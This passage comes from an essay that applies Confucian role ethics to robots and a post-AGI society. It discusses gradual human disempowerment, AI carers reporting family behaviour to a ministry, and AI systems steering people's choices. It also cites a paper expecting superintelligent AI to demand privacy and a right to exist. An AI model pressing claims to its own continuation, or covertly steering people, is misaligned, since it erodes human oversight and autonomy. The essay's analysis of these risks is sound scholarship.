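In 2021, Li drew two practical approaches from the classical Confucians. He suggests that followers of Mencius, who thought people were born with a moral heart, could give robots an overriding rule against doing harm. Followers of Xunzi, who thought people learned morality from society, could give robots many rules with none supreme, like the traffic laws that driverless cars follow. Robots of the second kind would pursue whatever goals people gave them. That seems a strong reason to prefer the first kind, although Maya's tutor would still need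 more than a ban on harm to decide when to give her a hint.

### Rites for robots

Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, released a video of employees kicking its humanoid robot Atlas and hitting it with a hockey stick. The video started an argument about what people owe to robots. Some philosophers have considered giving robots rights. A Confucian alternative, which develops Ames's idea of rites as rights, would give robots obligations within shared rituals instead of rights.

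Supporters of giving robots rites rather than rights borrow Ihara's example of a basketball team. They argue that if an engineer rehearsing for a nuclear accident with the robot Atlas recklessly puts it in danger, she does wrong because she fails to do her part in the team's work. This explanation doesn't require Atlas to have a right to safety. They add that rights would set people and robots against each other, while rites would make them teammates. They also think that people who abuse a machine made in their own image degrade themselves.

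The claim about degradation depends partly on how people behave afterwards. Earp and colleagues mention a 2019 study suggesting that politeness to digital assistants had no effect on politeness to other people. This is only weak evidence about Atlas, since snapping at a voice assistant is very different from beating a humanoid robot.

A bigger difficulty is that a list of role obligations might protect a later robot very badly if it could suffer. If Atlas can't suffer, it doesn't need rights or rites for its own sake. Supporters of the proposal think that kicking Atlas during tests is probably compatible with its good, because it exists to extend what human beings can do. The bride's mother-in-law could have defended her household in much the same way, by explaining what a bride is for. A robot that could suffer would need protection that didn't depend on its usefulness.

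The proposal also allows a robot to have authority over people if it is competent and committed to the good of everyone involved. An algorithm that directs warehouse workers may be very competent at moving parcels, but the company set its goals, and a worker who has to skip her break may doubt that they include her good. Supporters want workers to be able to object, and they accept that people should fall back on individual rights outside close, team-like communities. A warehouse with a thousand employees is probably not such a community, so its workers would need their own rights against the company, whatever the robot's status.

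Confucius called his disciple Zigong a jade sacrificial vessel, and supporters take this to mean that people become sacred through their part in a rite. If so, a robot that takes part in a rite might become sacred too. But Confucius also said that a cultivated person is not a vessel. A fine vessel may be the most a robot can become, while for Zigong it was presumably a stage on the way to becoming a cultivated person.

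### Confucianism in four words

Engineers who want an AI system to behave in a Confucian way have to turn the tradition into something they can measure. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for instructions that make a language model express several values at once without further training. Their method tests instructions on 50 prompts, keeps those that produce the best answers, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. Other AI models then score the answers to 800 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

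One set of values they test, called "Confucianism", consists of benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, which come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. Another set, called "Modern Liberalism", consists of universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation.

Jiang and colleagues ask whether one instruction can balance several values, so their sets of values don't need to be historically accurate for that purpose. They claim only that Confucian virtues "closely align" with the four values. Benevolence reasonably represents part of *ren*, and Confucius did value tradition.

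But the set omits remonstrance and includes conformity, which is close to what Yan Ying contrasted with harmony. A system could score 5 out of 5 on all four values and still behave like Liangqiu Ju, who agreed with everything the duke said. Confucians have also long claimed some of the values that the set assigns to liberals. The man who sees a child about to fall into a well feels concern for a stranger, which sounds like universalism. Confucius showed some self-direction when he accepted the new silk caps but kept bowing at the bottom of the steps.

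A list of values also leaves out who is speaking to whom. Suppose Hui, the astronomer with a sick father in Taiwan, asks a chatbot whether to take the job in Chile. If it has been instructed to express tradition, conformity and security, it may well advise her to stay. A Confucian friend of the family might start by asking why her brother, who lives twenty minutes away, has never spent an evening caring for their father, and might then ask him directly.

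## Designing a post-AGI society around roles

Hui's decision about Chile would look different if the observatory no longer needed astronomers. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, AI systems could do nearly all the work that people now do. People would lose both wages and roles, and a monthly government payment could replace only the wages.

Suppose machines taught Nora's class of nine-year-olds. The state could go on paying her salary, but she would have no pupils. In the 1991 essay that Rosemont and Ames reprinted, Rosemont wrote that only his students could make his life as a teacher significant, and that other people largely confer our identity on us. If he was right, Nora would lose more than an occupation:

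1. A person is the totality of the roles she lives in relation to specific others.
2. If machines do nearly all the work, many people lose the roles they had through work.
3. So many people lose part of what they consist of.
4. People achieve full personhood by living their roles well.
5. So many people also lose part of their chance to achieve it.

The trouble with this argument is that it applies to everyone who retires. If Nora's grandmother stopped teaching at 65, nobody would think there was less of her. On the weaker account of persons, she has lost something that shaped her for forty years and may miss it badly, but she has not lost part of herself. The loss is still serious, and a whole country might suffer it at once.

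Of the five central Confucian relations that Mencius lists, only the one between ruler and minister involves a job. The other four, between parents and children, spouses, siblings, and friends, would remain if paid work ended. But machines may compete for these roles too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a possible future in which AI companions serve as advisers, therapists and romantic partners as well as co-workers. It notes that machines can supply unlimited affection and patience, which most people can't easily get from other people.

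A marriage can survive when a machine does the cooking, the accounts and most of the listening. Confucius considered feeding one's parents the lesser part of *xiao* (filial piety), so he would have seen a family as more than the chores its members do. But chores bring people together, and a couple who no longer need each other for anything may seldom talk.

### Why a king wants more people

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about a loss of power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

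1. Economies, cultures and states at present serve people fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI systems can supply labour and thought more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use them instead of people.
4. People will then have less to bargain with, so their votes and protests will count for less too.
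5. So economies, cultures and states may stop serving people, even if no AI system rebels and each does what its owner asks.

For over a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. Businesses make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies may come to resemble one that relies on oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

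Mencius relied on the same kind of dependence. King Hui of Liang complained to him that his population wasn't growing (1A3), and Mencius told another king that humane government would make every farmer want to till his fields (1A7). Kings wanted farmers because farmers supplied grain and soldiers. A king whose machines did the farming and fighting would have much less reason to listen to Mencius, and would worry less about a minister who threatened to resign.

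The strength of this argument depends on whether governments look after people only because they need them. Modern states pay pensions to people who will never work again, though pensioners also vote and have children who work. Norway has remained a democracy since it found large oil fields in 1969, but it was already a stable one. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies as an assumption they share. If progress stalled, people might remain necessary for much longer. The argument still gives a good reason to set up protections early, as Norway did before it found oil, because they may be harder to win once nobody needs people's work.

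### Confucian advice for people who have enough

Rosemont recommended Confucianism partly as a philosophy for poor countries. Western philosophers since Plato, he said, had assumed at least some affluence when designing their ideal societies. The Confucians asked how to share out basic necessities when there weren't enough, and how people could live with dignity in the meantime. A society with plenty of everything would seem to have little use for their answers.

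However, machines that can do all the work don't guarantee plenty for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then become unaffordable even if entertainment were nearly free. In that case, Rosemont's recommendation would be as relevant as ever.

If everyone did have enough, Xunzi's Confucian argument for very unequal shares would be weaker, because he defended them as a way to stop people fighting over too few goods. His gatekeeper could then reasonably ask why the emperor should have so much more. A few things, such as houses by the sea, would still be scarce, but they would hardly justify so large a difference.

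Other Confucian ideas suit people who are already comfortable. Confucius says that a ruler should first make his people prosperous and then teach them (*Analects* 13.9). Mencius prescribed the five relations for people who were comfortable but uninstructed, so for him roles solve a problem that remains once people are comfortable. Rosemont could therefore have recommended the tradition to rich countries for the opposite reason.

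*Li* also creates roles that don't go to whoever performs a task best. A machine might give a better speech at a funeral than the dead man's daughter, but the mourners came to hear her. A village football team wouldn't replace its captain with a robot that kicks harder. A society without much useful work could still have plenty of hosts, godparents and choir leaders. I doubt this would satisfy everybody. A woman who used to run a hospital ward may find hosting a New Year dinner a poor substitute for saving lives.

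### Living with machines as companions

Some Chinese thinkers have begun to describe how people might live with advanced AI, often using the word *gongsheng* (共生), or "co-becoming". *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (Song and Zhan, 2024) collects essays on the idea from Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and scientific perspectives. In it, Bing Song, who directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, explains that the word translates the biological term "symbiosis" and also describes a world of "mutually embedded, co-existent and co-becoming entities". The microbiologist Liping Zhao applies the idea to the body, arguing that gut bacteria belong in the definition of a human being because nobody can stay healthy without them.

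This is close to Ames's idea of human becomings, and Song's colleagues group the two together. The Berggruen Institute's *Cuiling Issue III* places Ames's "zoeology", a philosophy that starts from living rather than being, beside several other East Asian challenges to the concept of the individual. Ames has also applied his view to AI. According to the institute's *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution* (2020), he gave a talk on why human culture is integral to nature and why the development of robotics is "natural".

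The idea of co-becoming (*gongsheng*) isn't enough to determine which relationships we should want. The German scientist who coined "symbiosis" in 1878 used it for any two organisms that live together, including a parasite and its host. A tapeworm and its human host are mutually embedded, and each affects what the other becomes. The same may be true of a chatbot company and a lonely customer. We need something besides co-becoming to explain why the customer deserves better.

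In a chapter summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*, Song proposes a more hopeful relationship, with AI systems treated as "companions" within a human ethical order. She believes that non-living things have the same metaphysical origin as people and can prompt people to examine themselves and grow spiritually. She returned to the subject in a lecture reported in the University of Tokyo's *7th Academic Frontier Lecture Series 2025* (2025), using the traditional concept of "things" (*wu*) to ask how people can co-become with AI. Her view gives people a reason to treat machines thoughtfully, but it gives less guidance to a man who has stopped calling his sister because of his machine companion.

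Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further and imagines a society that includes AI systems as members. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) doubt that an AI system much cleverer than people would keep to conventional human values. They expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. So they want people and AI systems to design shared values together, with people changing some of their own in the process.

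They propose giving AI systems a sense of self and empathy early on, much as adults teach a child. They say morality among mammals began with care for offspring and then widened to mates, relatives and larger groups. Confucius's disciple Youzi had a similar idea when he called *xiao* the root of *ren*. If engineers built a machine with real empathy, it might be able to live a role, not just perform it, and it might then have claims against the people around it.

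Zeng and colleagues list principles under which people should show empathy and respect the privacy of advanced AI systems, the systems should be altruistic and safe, and both should respect each other's rights and autonomy. They call the list a very initial design and concede that nothing guarantees the systems will live in harmony with us.

These proposals don't specify who should receive an income in a post-AGI society, who should look after the old, or who could change what a daughter owes her father. The Berggruen Institute's *Co-becoming* describes a governance workshop in Song's project, but the workshop was about governing the planet. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say they know of no compelling vision of how to integrate highly capable AI while people keep meaningful influence. The role-based and mixed designs that follow are therefore inferences from the older debate about roles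 and rights, and neither Ames nor Rosemont proposed them.

### Three designs

The American philosopher Robert Nozick provides the choice-based design. Rosemont quoted the opening words of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), "Individuals have rights", as the most foundational statement of the view he opposed. At the end of the book, Nozick argues that people differ too much for any one community to be best for everyone. He therefore proposes a framework in which people found, join and leave communities as they like. A community may be as strict as its members will accept, but it may not force anyone to join or stay. A minimal state above the communities protects people from force, theft and fraud.

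A hundred families could found a Confucian village within this framework. Role ethicists would object that its members joined as free individuals, so the framework already assumes Nozick's view that individuals come before their roles. The families' children, moreover, didn't choose to join. Nozick saw this difficulty and thought that somebody must make sure children learn about the alternatives, even if their parents would rather they didn't.

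The role-based design starts with the relationships people already have and organises money, housing and law to help people live them well. The mixed design gives everyone certain rights and an income whatever their roles, then spends public money to make relationships easier.

| | Choice-based | Role-based | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | People live in communities they would choose again | People live their roles well and in harmony | Relationships go well between people who could have left them |
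| What does public support pay for? | Protection only, or in a more generous version the same cash for everyone | People in recognised roles, such as a daughter caring for her father | The same income and basic care for everyone, and then time, travel and places to meet |
| Who may leave or remake a role? | Any adult who keeps her agreements | Someone who can persuade the other people in the relationship, or an official | Any adult may leave, and those who stay remake the role together |
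| Who defines roles? | Each community, for its members | Custom and families, with officials settling disputes | The people in them, within legal limits that apply to everyone |

Nozick's own version has a problem once machines do the work. If nobody may tax the machines' owners, most people will have no income, and people with no money can't move to another community, even if they are free to leave. The more generous version fixes this by giving everyone cash, but Nozick would have said that taxing the owners to pay for it violates their rights.

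A second problem remains even then, because a right to leave protects people less when nobody minds if they go. In Nozick's thought experiment, communities compete for members, and each member gets about as much as she contributes because someone who adds a lot can threaten to leave. But if machines produce nearly everything, most people add very little that a community would miss, apart from their company. Kulveit and colleagues find the same weakness in states, on a larger scale.

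The role-based design deals better with the loss of purpose, because it pays people to do things for one another. It works less well for people who lack the right relatives. A childless widower has no daughter for the state to pay, just as he would have nobody to claim support from under Singapore's law on supporting parents. Officials could recognise more roles, such as neighbour or friend, but they would then have to decide who counts as a friend.

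Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues to redistribute money and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A government with the mixed design could use such a subsidy to keep some jobs for people, but it should choose those jobs carefully. If machines teach fractions much better than Nora does, paying her to teach fractions gives her a role but means her pupils learn less. She might instead run the school play, or notice when a child has stopped eating lunch.

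### Hui, her father and the machine carer

Suppose all this has happened by the time Hui's father needs help. A machine lifts him out of bed, gives him his medicine on time and can stay with him all night. The observatory in Chile runs itself, but a group of people have settled nearby to watch the sky through their own telescopes, and Hui wants to join them. Her brother still lives twenty minutes away.

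Under the generous version of the choice-based design, Hui and her father each receive the same income. She moves to Chile and he hires the carer. If they are both content, the design has worked about as well as it can, and Hui has a freedom that few daughters in her position have ever had. If her father is lonely, he is free to move to a community with better company. But he can't get out of bed alone, so he is in no position to try several communities, and the firm that provides his carer may change or withdraw it. The design also gives Hui no reason to come home, although she may have reasons of her own.

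Under the role-based design, the state pays Hui a stipend for looking after her father. The machine does the lifting and leaves supper to her. Her father sees her every evening, she knows that he wants her there, and an official writes to her brother to remind him that he has duties as a son too. Many families might be happy with this arrangement, but Hui loses her income if she goes to Chile, and her father may start to wonder whether she comes for him or for the money. The state also needs to know whether she is really looking after him, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the machine.

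The mixed design gives Hui's father a carer and an income whether or not he has children. Hui receives her own income whether she lives in Taiwan or Chile. Public money pays for her flights home and for a spare room in her father's flat. Each Thursday, the machine asks her brother whether he would like to cook supper, and cooks it if he says no. Hui might spend half the year in Chile. Her father can still tell her that he wishes she would stay, and she can agree that she should.

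The designs differ most sharply if Hui never comes home and neither she nor her father minds. Jennifer Bourne, also of the Berggruen Institute, argues in a chapter of the Institute's book that people can come to see care robots as genuine companions if designers match the robots' voice, appearance and manner to the culture. Hui's father might grow so fond of such a robot that he stopped missing his daughter. Nothing has gone wrong by Nozick's standard, but a role ethicist would say that father and daughter have lost something important without noticing it.

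I think the role ethicist is probably right about the loss, but it would be a mistake to give her the power to prevent it. She might want the machine to be slightly worse company so that Hui's father still wanted his children, but if they stayed away anyway, he would be lonelier. Or she might want the law to make Hui visit, but an official with that power could also send a woman back to the father who used to beat her. The mixed design can make visits cheap and pleasant, but beyond that it has to let some families drift apart.

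### A role that nobody can refuse

The role-based design becomes dangerous if AI systems also run the government. Suppose Hui misses four suppers. The carer reports this to a ministry, which stops Hui's stipend and cancels her permission to travel. She appeals, and an AI judge applies the ministry's definition of a daughter. Nobody has broken a law or been cruel to her, and she and her father may be the only people involved.

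Rulers used to need many people to do this. A village constable who knew Hui's family might have looked the other way, and a clerk might have lost her file out of pity. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials have always used discretion in applying the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Even a dictator had to keep them reasonably loyal. AI systems could do all these people's work, and could also predict protests and prevent them.

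Remonstrance would fail for related reasons. A minister who objected to his ruler was close enough to see what was going wrong, and the ruler usually had some reason to keep him. In an AI-run state, a person may not understand the laws well enough to see what is wrong with them. Even if she does, the government doesn't need her work, and it pays the income she lives on. Using the state to protect people from losing their wages makes them depend on the state, which gains economic power over them just as they lose theirs over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

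Engineers could build machines that object to a ruler's plans. A thousand artificial Yan Yings pointing out flaws would be better than a thousand that agreed with him, but whoever controls the machines could switch off the objections. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Such a delegate would help Hui with her appeal if it worked for her and the ministry couldn't alter it.

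Zeng and colleagues want people to keep the "ultimate decision", but they don't specify which people. Their requirement would be met even if one man at the head of the ministry made every final decision about what daughters owe. Their principles mostly cover what people and machines owe each other, and give little protection against a ruler whose machines are perfectly loyal to him.

Ames and Rosemont would detest such a state. Nobody can order two people to be friends, and a daughter who comes to supper because a machine is counting is not living her role well in their sense. They could fairly call the result sameness rather than harmony. But the ministry would say that it was only helping people to live their roles, and Hui would need something stronger than a better definition. These rights would help her most:

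- A right to an income and basic care that doesn't depend on any role, so that the ministry can't starve her into being a daughter.
- A right to leave a role, which includes moving away, without losing that income.
- A right to privacy at home, so that the carer may tell her father's doctor about his tremor but may not tell the ministry about her suppers.
- A right to have a person hear her appeal, with reasons she can understand and the power to overrule the machine.
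- Rights to speak, organise and vote, so that she and other daughters can change what the law expects of them.

All of these are claim-rights. Hui may assert them against officials she has never met, and she may also choose to stay with her father every night. Only the last group would let her change the rules for other people as well as escape them herself.

A choice-based society would need most of these rights too. An AI system that recommends communities could steer people towards ones that suit its owner, so that few people thought of leaving even though they were free to. Nozick's framework guards against force and fraud, but a system with detailed information about a person's weaknesses may be able to steer them over time without using either.

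Legal rights won't be enough if machines run the courts and the police as well, because somebody has to be able to make the government respect them. A society could require the consent of many separate people before a machine may arrest anyone or cut off an income, which would restore some of the check once provided by constables and clerks who could refuse orders. It could also spread ownership of the machines widely, so that people's incomes don't all come from one ministry. Both measures would have drawbacks, and Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that limit AI to come under pressure from countries that don't. They say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

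When people secure their rights matters more in a post-AGI society than in an ordinary family. Joseph Chan's fallback rights can help a wife after her marriage breaks down because the law already existed. If the people of a post-AGI society ask for rights only after their relationship with the government has broken down, they may have nothing left to bargain with. They would have to secure those rights while the government still needs people as teachers, soldiers and taxpayers.
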